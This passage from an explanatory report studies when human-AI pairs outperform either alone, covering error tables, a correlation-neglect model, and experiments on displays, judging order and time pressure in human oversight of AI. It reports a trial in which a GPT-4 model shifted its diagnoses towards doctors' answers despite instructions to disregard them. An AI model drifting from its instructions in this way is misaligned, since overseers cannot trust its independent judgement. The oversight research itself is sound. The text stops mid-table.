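A joint record is useful only if it shows that the human does better on some kinds of case and the AI on others. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) divide cases into kinds, such as sharp and blurred images, and give the human and the algorithm an average error on each. They assume that the pair's error on each kind lies between the human's and the algorithm's. The pair can then have a lower average error than either alone only if the human is better on some kinds and the algorithm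 on others. The human's influence must also vary between kinds, because a pair with a fixed weighting never beats both.

They illustrate this with doctors who grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. In every row below, the doctor alone is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. Half the patients are kind 1 and half are kind 2.

| | Doctor's error (kind 1, kind 2) | Algorithm's error (kind 1, kind 2) | Pair's average error |
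|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor relies on the wrong side | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Doctor relies mostly on the right side | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Same reliance, larger differences | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.45 |

In the last two rows, the doctor's judgement gets a weight of 25% on kind 1 and 75% on kind 2. This beats the algorithm's 0.5 only in the last row, where the two differ more. In the first row, the pair does worse than either side alone. Nobody could distinguish these situations using only the averages of 0.75 and 0.5.

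A human and an AI can still complement each other when the same cases are hard for both. In another of the paper's examples, the doctor and the algorithm both have larger errors on kind 1 (1.48 and 0.53) than on kind 2 (0.02 and 0.47). With the same weights, the pair's average error is again 0.45.

Complementarity can increase the error for some patients. In the last row of the table, the error for kind 2 rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the pair. Donahue and colleagues prove that a pair that beats both the human and the algorithm overall can't also improve on the human for every kind of case. If it did, the algorithm would have to be better than the human on every kind, and then the pair could not beat the algorithm. This matters most when the kinds correspond to groups of people, such as men and women.

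Shi's team found real differences of this sort. CulturalBench asks for a true-or-false judgement on each of four proposed answers, and usually exactly one is true. Among questions that only one side got right, the humans were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times when Sonnet had marked several answers as true. When Sonnet had marked exactly one as true, Sonnet was right 133 times and the humans 20 times. Following the humans in the first situation and Sonnet in the second would have settled 84% of these 272 disagreements correctly, compared with 57% for always following Sonnet. The number of answers Sonnet marks as true is known before the correct answer is, but its usefulness here comes from a quirk of the dataset. The 84% was also calculated from the same answers that revealed the pattern, so the rule would need checking on new questions.

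Some patterns of mistakes are harder to use. On one group of household-robot tasks, the humans correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the humans accepted. When they disagreed on safe instructions, Sonnet was right 15 times and the humans once. Sending the unsafe instructions to humans and the safe ones to Sonnet would require knowing in advance which were safe, which is the question they have to answer.

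### When the table misleads

Wrong reference answers can make it look as if the human could correct the AI when there is nothing to correct. Suppose the AI is right on all 100 scans and the radiologist disagrees with it on 25. If the reference answer is wrong on 10% of those 25, the table will show two or three scans where she was right and the AI was wrong, although there were none.

Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose labels they judged at least 90% accurate, but still found some doubtful labels. In one dataset of 800 items, the right answer was whichever reply the original user had preferred, but the judges did not see the earlier conversation. One preferred reply ended by asking about a film. Both AIs rejected it, but all three unassisted raters chose it, so the item counts as a human correction. Without the earlier conversation, it is hard to say who reasoned better.

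A table is also of little use if the human or the AI already gets nearly every answer right. An AI that is right 96% of the time leaves an opportunity of at most 4%. The researchers therefore looked for tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, and dropped several on which AI was already close to perfect. This makes sense for studying how to combine answers, but it means the 12.7% comes from tasks chosen partly because they are hard for AI. The opportunity may be much smaller in everyday work.

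Errors in collecting the answers can distort the table too. On CulturalBench, the researchers' software at first threw out 25.8% of the unassisted ratings because the answers were in an unexpected format, such as "1. TRUE" instead of "1: TRUE". On another dataset, leftover early data gave the unassisted committees about seven members instead of three, which made them look more accurate than they should have.

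Finally, there may be too few disagreements to learn from. In the made-up example, the AI is right in 15 of 25 disagreements, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 79%, so the hospital can't tell which side is usually right. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 370 disagreements. At 25 disagreements per 100 scans, the hospital would need nearly 1,500 scans, and more if it wants separate results for different kinds of scan.

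The hospital can save some work by concentrating its most careful checks, such as biopsies or long follow-up, on the scans where the human and the AI disagree. Only these scans affect the opportunity or show which of the two is more accurate. To estimate the ceiling, the hospital still needs reliable answers for a sample of the scans where they agree, since both may be wrong.

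## Choosing what information each side gets and shows

A record of past scans shows how often the radiologist and the AI make different mistakes, but not why. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces the differences to information and capability. The radiologist may have talked to the patient and read the medical record, while the AI has only the pixels of the scan. The AI may have learned from thousands of past records she has never seen. Even with the same information, a person and an AI process it differently. An AI can pick up tiny variations in an image, while a person can learn a task from a few examples and reason about causes.

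Hemmer and colleagues ran one experiment on differences in information and another on differences in capability. In the first, they trained an AI to estimate house prices from tabular data. People received its estimate and could also look at a photograph of the house, which the AI did not have. In the second, people classified images with help from AI models whose abilities differed from theirs to varying degrees. Both kinds of difference increased how much a pair could gain by using the more accurate partner on each case, and pairs did better than either partner alone.

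A hospital can change who gets which information more easily than it can change what people and programs can do. But showing a radiologist the AI's answer does not always help, because that answer may be based on evidence the radiologist already has.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a nodule is at first as likely as not. A blurred spot on the scan multiplies the odds of a nodule by four, and the patient's history divides them by six. The odds are then 4 to 6, a 40% chance, so the radiologist leans towards "no nodule". The program then reports odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a nodule. If the program based those odds only on the same blurred spot, they give her no new information. But if she treats them as fresh evidence, she multiplies her own odds by four again, gets 16 to 6, a 73% chance, and changes her answer.

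This mistake is called correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. The six researchers at MIT and Northwestern University who defined the value of an AI to a human in the framework described earlier have since built a fuller model of it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers yes-or-no questions and treats evidence as a set of cues, such as the blurred spot or a line in the patient's record. The human and the AI each have some of the cues, and some may be available to both.

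Each side's capability, written τ (tau), is the total strength of its cues. A side working alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)). Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84.1%. Φ is unrelated to the φ used earlier to measure the correlation of errors.

Information overlap, written λ (lambda), is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. It ranges from 0, when all the cues are new to her, to 1, when none are.

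The last two ingredients describe her behaviour. Correlation awareness is how much of the overlap she allows for, and it is zero under complete correlation neglect. Trust, written t, is the weight she puts on the AI's evidence as a fraction of the weight her beliefs about the overlap would justify. At t = 1 she applies no discount, and at t = 0.25 she uses a quarter of that weight.

A person who neglects the overlap adds the AI's evidence, multiplied by her trust, to her own. The pair is then right with probability

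Φ( (τ_H + t × τ_A) ÷ √(2 × (τ_H + t² × τ_A + 2 × t × λ × τ_A)) )

where H stands for the human and A for the AI. The term containing λ is the penalty for double-counting. It makes the denominator larger as the overlap grows, and so lowers the accuracy.

In one hypothetical case, a radiologist with a capability of 2 is right 84.1% of the time alone, and an AI with a capability of 0.8 is right 73.6% of the time. The radiologist trusts the AI fully and ignores any overlap in their evidence. If there is no overlap, the fraction is 2.8 ÷ √5.6, or about 1.18, and the pair is right about 88.2% of the time. If she already has 90% of the AI's evidence, the fraction falls to 2.8 ÷ √8.48, or about 0.96, and the pair is right only about 83.2% of the time, which is worse than she does alone.

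Trusting the AI less has opposite effects in these two situations:

| Pair's accuracy | No overlap | 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 88.2% | 83.2% |
| A quarter of full trust | 86.1% | 84.2% |

She loses about two points by distrusting the AI when its evidence is new to her, but distrust protects her from double-counting when she already has most of that evidence. Even someone who allowed perfectly for the 90% overlap would reach only 84.2%, because the AI has so little to add.

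### When the pair, the human or the AI is best

With the human's ability held fixed, the formula divides all possible AIs into three regions. Kong and colleagues call them impairment, where the human alone is the most accurate; complementarity, where the pair is; and automation, where the AI alone is. For the same radiologist, with full trust and complete correlation neglect, the boundaries fall here:

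| Overlap | Radiologist alone is best if the AI's accuracy is | Pair is best if it is | AI alone is best if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | at any level | never |
| 50% | never | below 89.8% | above 89.8% |
| 90% | below 81.4% | 81.4% to 85.0% | above 85.0% |
| 100% | below 84.1% | never | above 84.1% |

As the overlap grows, the range where the pair is best shrinks from both ends, until at complete overlap the pair can at most tie with the others. At high overlap, a better AI can also make the pair worse. At 90% overlap, raising the AI's accuracy from 60% to 70% lowers the pair's accuracy from 83.6% to 83.1%, because the stronger signal gives the radiologist more evidence to count twice.

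A person who allowed correctly for the overlap and trusted the AI fully would never do worse than either side alone. So in the model, the human-only and AI-only regions come from how people use the AI's information, not from the information itself. Kong and colleagues draw a rule from the regions: withhold the AI's answer when the AI is too weak, show it in the middle band, and let the AI decide alone once it is strong enough.

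The formula also implies that giving the program information the radiologist already has can make the pair less accurate, even if the program itself improves. With no overlap, the pair is right 88.2% of the time. Doubling the AI's capability to 1.6 raises its own accuracy from 73.6% to 81.4%, but the effect on the pair depends on the source of the added evidence. If that evidence is new to the radiologist, perhaps patterns from thousands of similar patients, the pair's accuracy rises to 91.0%. If it comes from notes she has already read, half of the AI's evidence now overlaps with hers, and the pair's accuracy falls to 86.8%. A test of the AI alone would show the same improvement in both cases.

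Making the AI larger may not reduce the overlap. Kong and colleagues prove that if an AI picks up cues at random from a fixed pool, the expected overlap equals the share of the pool that the human already has, however capable the AI is. Different training data could change this, and they recommend training AI to supply what people miss. Instructions alone seem to be a weak substitute. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that prompting models to make different errors from humans had limited success on forecasting questions. A hospital would first have to find out which evidence goes unused. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a framework for measuring how much each available signal would improve the decisions that people and AI already make.

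The model simplifies a good deal. Its main version assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that all cues are equally strong and independent of one another given the correct answer. The researchers relax some of these assumptions in extensions. They also assume that people combine evidence by a weighted sum, know how capable both sides are, and receive everything the AI's evidence implies, though a screen that displays only "nodule found" conveys much less. The model also treats both kinds of error as equally bad and ignores the time a decision takes.

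### Whether people double-count in practice

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with professional radiologists that varied whether they received AI predictions and whether they received the patient's history. According to Amin and colleagues, the AI predictions made diagnoses worse in some situations because the radiologists combined them imperfectly with what they already knew. Amin and colleagues also cite the experiment as evidence that experts neglect overlap between sources of information, which is called correlation neglect. Image-reading programs usually lack information like the patient's history, so varying it separately lets researchers compare the value of more context with the value of a second opinion on the same image.

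Kong and colleagues tested their own model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The researchers kept only the workers who first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw the AI's response and gave a final answer. They also dropped cases in which the AI did not choose an option, which left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

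In this experiment, seeing the AI's response raised workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, but neither human-AI pair clearly beat the AI alone. With GPT-4o, the pair was right 85.1% of the time and the AI alone 88.4%. With Llama, the pair's 79.5% and the AI's 78.7% were too close to distinguish.

The workers' main problem was that they trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence 0.285 times the ideal weight (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322). To test how this affected accuracy, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's first answer and the AI's, using the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers. Accuracy rose from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably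 because they could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not.

The figure "a quarter of the ideal weight" probably overstates how stubborn the workers were. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by its success rate over up to 50 attempts at each question. The workers saw a single response without the success rate, so some of their apparent distrust may have come from not knowing which answers were reliable.

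ChatBench is also a poor test of the claim that double-counting does harm, because the estimated overlap between person and AI was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. According to the model, if people with a trust of 0.285 ignored the overlap completely, no AI could make them do worse than they did alone unless the overlap exceeded 0.86. The data also ruled out that the workers ignored the overlap completely, but were not enough to estimate how much of it they allowed for. AI assistants that read the same image as a radiologist may well overlap with her far more than a chatbot overlaps with an online worker, but ChatBench cannot show by how much.

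### Advice changes what the human contributes

In the model, the human's own evidence is fixed, and she forms a judgement before weighing the AI's answer against it. But someone who sees the AI's suggestion while still thinking may look for less evidence, or only for evidence that confirms it, which may make her own judgement less useful as a check on the AI.

Shi and colleagues looked for this on their 3,957 questions about overseeing AI. Committees of three unassisted raters had answered 62.5% of them correctly. Other raters answered the same questions with help, and Claude Sonnet gave some of these raters up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The candidates appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in them, so that raters could not simply pick the one it ranked highest.

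With the candidates, committees were right 61.7% of the time, so the candidates seem to have made almost no difference overall. But the committees' accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong. Sonnet alone was wrong on 34.7% of the questions, so the opportunity shrank from 12.7% to about 7.1%, and the oracle ceiling dropped from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

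Offering alternatives did little to help people notice a mistake. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% of the time when judging which reply a user had preferred. Raters couldn't see the ranking, so the rationale for the favourite may have been more persuasive, or they may have chosen the wrong answer for the same reasons that Sonnet ranked it first.

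The other kind of help was meant to leave the hard parts to the human. Gemini broke each question into subtasks and answered each one several times. If its answers agreed, it suggested an answer that the rater could edit; otherwise it left the subtask to the rater. It then combined the results into a final answer for the rater to review. Committees working this way were right 64.5% of the time, up from 62.5% and about a point above Gemini alone. But on questions that Gemini alone got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, which lowered the ceiling from 76.6% to about 71.4%.

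Gemini left the raters less to do than the design suggests. On the questions about customs around the world, it filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none open in 86.5% of sessions, so the raters were mostly checking its answers.

The effects varied widely by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small set of questions about bias and fairness. Candidates lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions, but the helper could not search the web, while the version of Sonnet that supplied the comparison score could. With the household robots, raters correctly rejected 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with candidates and 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose with help. An overseer whose job is to stop unsafe plans would probably not accept that tradeoff.

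These comparisons do not establish that the help caused the changes. Shi and colleagues describe them as observational, and each kind of help used a different model, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from that of the model. The raters also saw what the assistant produced in their own session, which was not always the answer the researchers scored as the AI's. Still, both methods showed the same pattern, which is what one would expect if people were adopting the AI's mistakes along with its correct answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), from which the researchers adapted both methods, had already found little room for humans to improve on the AI's accuracy. Humans were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items in that study, and simply combining their judgements added 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy.

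### People stop saying "I don't know"

A radiologist can also contribute by recognising that she cannot tell what a scan shows, so that somebody orders another scan or asks a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects people's readiness to admit that they don't know, in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. They chose details that the AI, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so its advice was rarely worth following.

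In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask for the AI's answer. The rate fell similarly, from 35% to 1%, in another experiment where the AI's advice appeared automatically.

Access to the AI made people less accurate and more confident. When nothing depended on their answers, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. In the experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Since people with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, the advice must have replaced some answers they would otherwise have got right.

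The researchers then paid people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder at every question. People without AI now declined to answer 41% of the time. People with AI declined 8% of the time, up from 2% when no money was at stake. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. At those rates, a typical participant would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it.

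These experiments don't measure whether AI advice is useful on balance, because the researchers selected questions on which it was bad. When an AI is usually right, accepting its answer instead of saying "I don't know" may be reasonable, and nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses would drop as much in that case. Answering film trivia for small sums is also very different from making a diagnosis. But the drop is large enough to be a concern for any workflow that relies on people to flag the cases they are unsure about. A hospital can check for it by giving radiologists an "unsure" option and counting how often they use it with and without the AI's finding on the screen.

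### Choosing what to put on the screen

A program can show its verdict, its confidence, its reasoning, several possible answers, or only the evidence it found. The 2024 meta-analysis found no clear benefit from showing explanations or confidence.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these displays more directly, using a task that resembles fact-checking. Raters judged whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini model was accurate, and they could search the web. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched for sources, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that gave the majority verdict as its confidence.

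On all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, it was right 60.5% of the time, while unassisted raters in the main comparison were right 69.3% of the time. The researchers tested whether a fact-checker less accurate than the raters could still improve their accuracy.

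They tested nine displays against no help, with different raters for each and about 72 raters per group. The clearest differences were these:

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Helped | No clear harm | No clear gain |
| Verdict and confidence | Helped | Harmed | No clear gain |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Helped | Harmed | No clear gain |
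| Two opposing arguments | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear gain |
| Search results only | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear gain |
| Search results and selected quotations | Helped | No clear harm | Gain of 4 points |

Raters were persuaded most when they saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together. They were then right 86% of the time when the AI was right but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Raters who saw a verdict with its confidence score still followed wrong verdicts too often, even though the AI's confidence was low for all of these sentences and the screen described it as low.

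Showing raters two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", neither misled nor helped them. Jain and colleagues suspect that the raters may have ignored the arguments.

Only the search results with selected quotations raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. Raters in this group did not see the AI's verdict. When that verdict was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, a difference small enough that it could be chance. A plausible reason is that a quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the terms of Kong and colleagues' model, the quotations gave raters new cues without a summary that counted those cues again.

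This is encouraging but not yet strong evidence, because nine displays were tested against one baseline and a single result of this strength (p = 0.023) could quite easily be luck. In a later, larger round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and the quotations made no significant difference. Raters shown the reasoning, verdict and confidence now did significantly worse than raters with no help. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, since unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Help that gives beginners information they lack may mostly give experienced raters what they would have found anyway. The first benefit may also have been partly chance.

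The same uncertainty affects their main result. When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority of unassisted raters decided the rest, accuracy on the full set was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. With raters who saw the quotations, it reached 91.3%. But those raters took part later, and some had already practised on the task. In the still later round, the combination reached 90.3% with unassisted raters. The quotations may therefore account for only part of the two-point improvement.

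How well a confidence display works depends partly on whether the confidence is informative, and ordinary chatbot answers often include no sign of how reliable they are. UC Irvine's *People overestimate reliability of AI-assisted language tools* (2025) describes research led by Mark Steyvers on what he calls the calibration gap, the difference between what language models can answer correctly and what people think they can. Phrases that express uncertainty can help narrow this gap. Jain's results suggest a limit, since raters over-relied on the fact-checker's verdicts even though its confidence was fairly well calibrated. Even if a confidence of 60% correctly indicates that many such verdicts are wrong, raters can't tell from it which ones are.

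It is harder to give a radiologist evidence without a verdict than it is to give a fact-checker the same. A quotation from a website can support either answer, but a box drawn around a spot on a scan already suggests a nodule. The program could show her similar past scans with their confirmed diagnoses, some with nodules and some without, which would add information she does not have. Whether that would help is an open question. To answer it, the hospital would have to measure her accuracy separately on the scans the program gets right and the scans it gets wrong, not just overall. A display can improve her accuracy on the first group while leading her to correct fewer of the program's errors, and the hospital keeps her in the process to correct those errors.

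## Choosing who judges first and how much time there is

The hospital also has to decide when the radiologist sees what the program found, which involves three matters of timing. The order of judgements is whether she reads the scan before or after seeing the program's answer. The time to think is how long she can spend on each case. The time left to act is how long she has to change the decision before it takes effect, since a careful second look doesn't help a patient who has already gone home with the wrong treatment.

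### What a change of order can do

With AI first, the radiologist sees the program's finding before reading the scan. With human first, she commits to a finding before seeing the program's, and may then revise her own. With both at once, the scan and the program's finding appear together.

Any order can lead to anchoring, which means staying too close to whichever answer came first. If the program has already marked a spot, she may be too quick to call it a nodule. If she has already written "no nodule", she may defend that answer when the program is right.

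Changing who judges first can affect how often a person follows the AI without helping her know when to follow it. Following it at random can never beat whichever of the two is better alone, so a new order produces complementarity only if it also helps her tell good advice from bad.

### Early results on the order of judgements

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two orders of judgment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. A red triangle marked every finding in which the AI had at least 60% confidence.

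The triangles had a large effect on people who saw them from the start. These radiologists reported 48% of the findings for which the AI's confidence was just above 60%, but only 20% of those just below it, although the AI's estimates were almost the same. Radiologists who had answered first reported 40% and 25%.

Those who had answered first hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers and revised about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's.

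Neither order was clearly more accurate. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start were right 91% of the time, compared with 90% for those who gave their own answers first and 94% for the AI alone. Accuracy is a crude measure here because only about 7% of the findings were present, so marking every finding absent would have scored 93%. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, seeing the AI's answers early raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when the AI was wrong. The order mattered less for findings that needed immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully regardless of the AI's answers.

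Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested human-first judgement as one kind of cognitive forcing, which means making a person commit to a judgement, or wait, before seeing the AI's answer. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

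| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI's suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that on the questions the AI got right, people scored about 67% with forcing and 72% without it. If those rough figures held elsewhere, forcing would raise accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. With a more accurate AI, forcing would be worthwhile only if the errors it prevented were more serious than the ones it caused.

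The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people judge first over a simple delay. Workers also gave the worst ratings to the designs that led to the least over-reliance. A hospital that chose the interface its radiologists liked best might therefore pick the one that lets the most errors through.

### When the AI copies the human

More recent work with language models has found that the order makes little overall difference. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The AI alone scored 87%.

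The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from −1.7 to +7.6. But doctors in the AI-first group scored about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory, so this result needs repeating.

The trial also found that human-first judgement can bias the model. Doctors pasted their answers into the conversation along with the case, and the model's own analysis moved towards those answers despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when the model had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not.

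A second opinion that repeats the first adds little information, and the doctor may mistake the agreement for confirmation. The hospital can avoid this by running the model on the case alone and storing its answer before the doctor's answer is entered. The doctor and the model can then assess the case separately, in either order, and the hospital can compare their answers afterwards. A program that receives only the scan cannot copy the radiologist's answer.

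Experienced people also anchor on the AI. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when they saw a language model's explanation first.

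### A trial in which judging first did not help

The argument for having the human judge first is that her independent answer can help her catch the AI's mistakes. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI that got steadily worse.

The researchers recruited 48 people in Germany, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each person listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, half of them abnormal, and classified each as normal or abnormal. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the AI's advice was right on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. The researchers had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of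 a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's advice just before hearing the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the advice, and could then listen again and revise.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, people with the AI did worse than the AI alone. From the second block on, they did better than the AI but worse than people's own first answers. The accuracy of those first answers, which only the judge-first group gave, did not decline significantly over the four blocks. The participants could evidently still do the task, but they changed some of their correct answers after seeing the AI's.

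In the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw the advice first. Each recording had only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so the judge-first group ended up agreeing with it on 48% of the recordings.

This does not establish that judging first is harmful. The difference between the groups varied significantly from block to block (p = 0.037), but over all four blocks neither group did significantly better. The gap in the last block is 12.5 points, or one recording in eight. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported spread of scores with 24 people in each group, is roughly −2 to +27 points. The result is stronger evidence against a large benefit from judging first than for harm.

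Few people realised that the AI had failed. Afterwards, only six of the 48, three in each group, mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, even though its accuracy had dropped from 90% to zero.

### Why the results on judging first differ

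A person who judges first forms her own answer, but she still has to keep it when the AI wrongly contradicts her. The veterinary radiologists, who had a median of nine years' experience, gave way to the AI in about one in twenty disagreements. The people in the heart-sound trial were much less sure of themselves. Nearly half had no professional experience, and they rated their own skill at listening to hearts 3 out of 5 on average.

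Their confidence in their first answers also fell during the trial, although those answers were not getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people questioned their own judgement instead of the AI's. Judging first may have added to this doubt, because people who have just committed to an answer take each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. People who saw the advice first may have faced fewer open disagreements with it. The trial did not test this explanation.

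How easily a person can check the AI probably matters too. In the meal experiment, the simulated AI failed by overlooking an ingredient that anyone could see in the picture. A faint heart murmur is harder to verify, and listening again may not reduce a person's doubt.

Asking the human to judge first is therefore most promising when she is competent at the task, has good reason to trust her own judgement, and can check the disputed point. A student using an AI advertised as 96% accurate may meet none of these conditions.

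Even then, having the doctor judge first gives the hospital a record of her independent answers, which the other orders do not. Suppose she is right on 80% of heart sounds alone, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She would disagree with a 90% accurate AI on 26% of recordings, and with one that is always wrong on 80%. Somebody comparing her first answers with the AI's would see disagreements roughly triple, even if she switched to the AI's answer every time. If the hospital stores only her final answers, it loses much of that warning.

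### How much time there is to think

Asking the radiologist to judge first may take longer, but the extra time seems modest. The veterinary radiologists spent about 190 seconds per image on average in either order. In the GPT-4 trial, doctors took 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 seconds when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference rose to 92 seconds when Everett and colleagues excluded six people who had not followed the instructions. With a 92-second difference, a doctor would finish about 5.0 cases an hour instead of 5.7.

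In an emergency, having people decide before they see the AI's advice may be too slow. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment that compared showing AI advice before and after a person's first decision. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice before deciding were faster and about as accurate. This supports showing the AI's answer first when the AI is reasonably reliable and time is short.

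Time pressure can also make people rely on the AI more. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of reliance on AI, cites seven studies as robust evidence that people rely more on external tools under time pressure. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* also reports the apparently opposite finding that people were more likely to give up their first decision and accept the AI's advice when they had more time.

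Both findings make sense if people in a hurry settle on whichever answer is already there. Accepting the AI's answer is quickest for someone who has not yet formed her own, but once she has committed to an answer, keeping it is quicker than reconsidering. A rushed radiologist would then rely too much on the AI if it goes first and too little if she does. This is only a plausible reading of studies that used different tasks, and one experiment that varied both order and time could test it directly.

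More time does not guarantee better judgement either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake deliberated longer but tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. Perhaps they spent the extra time looking for reasons to believe the AI.

Time, however, strictly limits how much a reviewer can check. Suppose she receives 120 approval requests an hour. Without breaks, she has 30 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, she can do only 30 an hour, a quarter of the total. She can check a random quarter properly and approve the rest unchecked, but then three quarters of the dangerous requests will get past her even if she makes no mistakes. Or she can glance at all 120 and hope that the dangerous ones look unusual.

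Her employer could hire three more reviewers or have a program select the 30 riskiest requests. If those 30 included 80% of the dangerous ones, she could catch up to 80% with the same hour of work. The other 20% would go through without any human check, however careful she was, so the selection would matter more than her skill.

### How much time is left to act

A person can reach a good judgement too late. Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 km/h while the driver reads, and it signals her to take over because of an obstacle 150 metres ahead. She has to look up, understand the road, and move her hands and feet before she can brake. In that time, the car travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by her takeover time.

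At 120 km/h, the car covers about 33 metres every second. Braking hard from that speed, at 7 metres per second squared, takes 79 metres. To stop before the obstacle, she has to start braking within the first 71 metres, which gives her about 2.1 seconds after the warning. At 60 km/h she would have about 7.8 seconds.

| Takeover time | Distance before braking at 60 km/h | Distance before braking at 120 km/h |
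|---|---|---|
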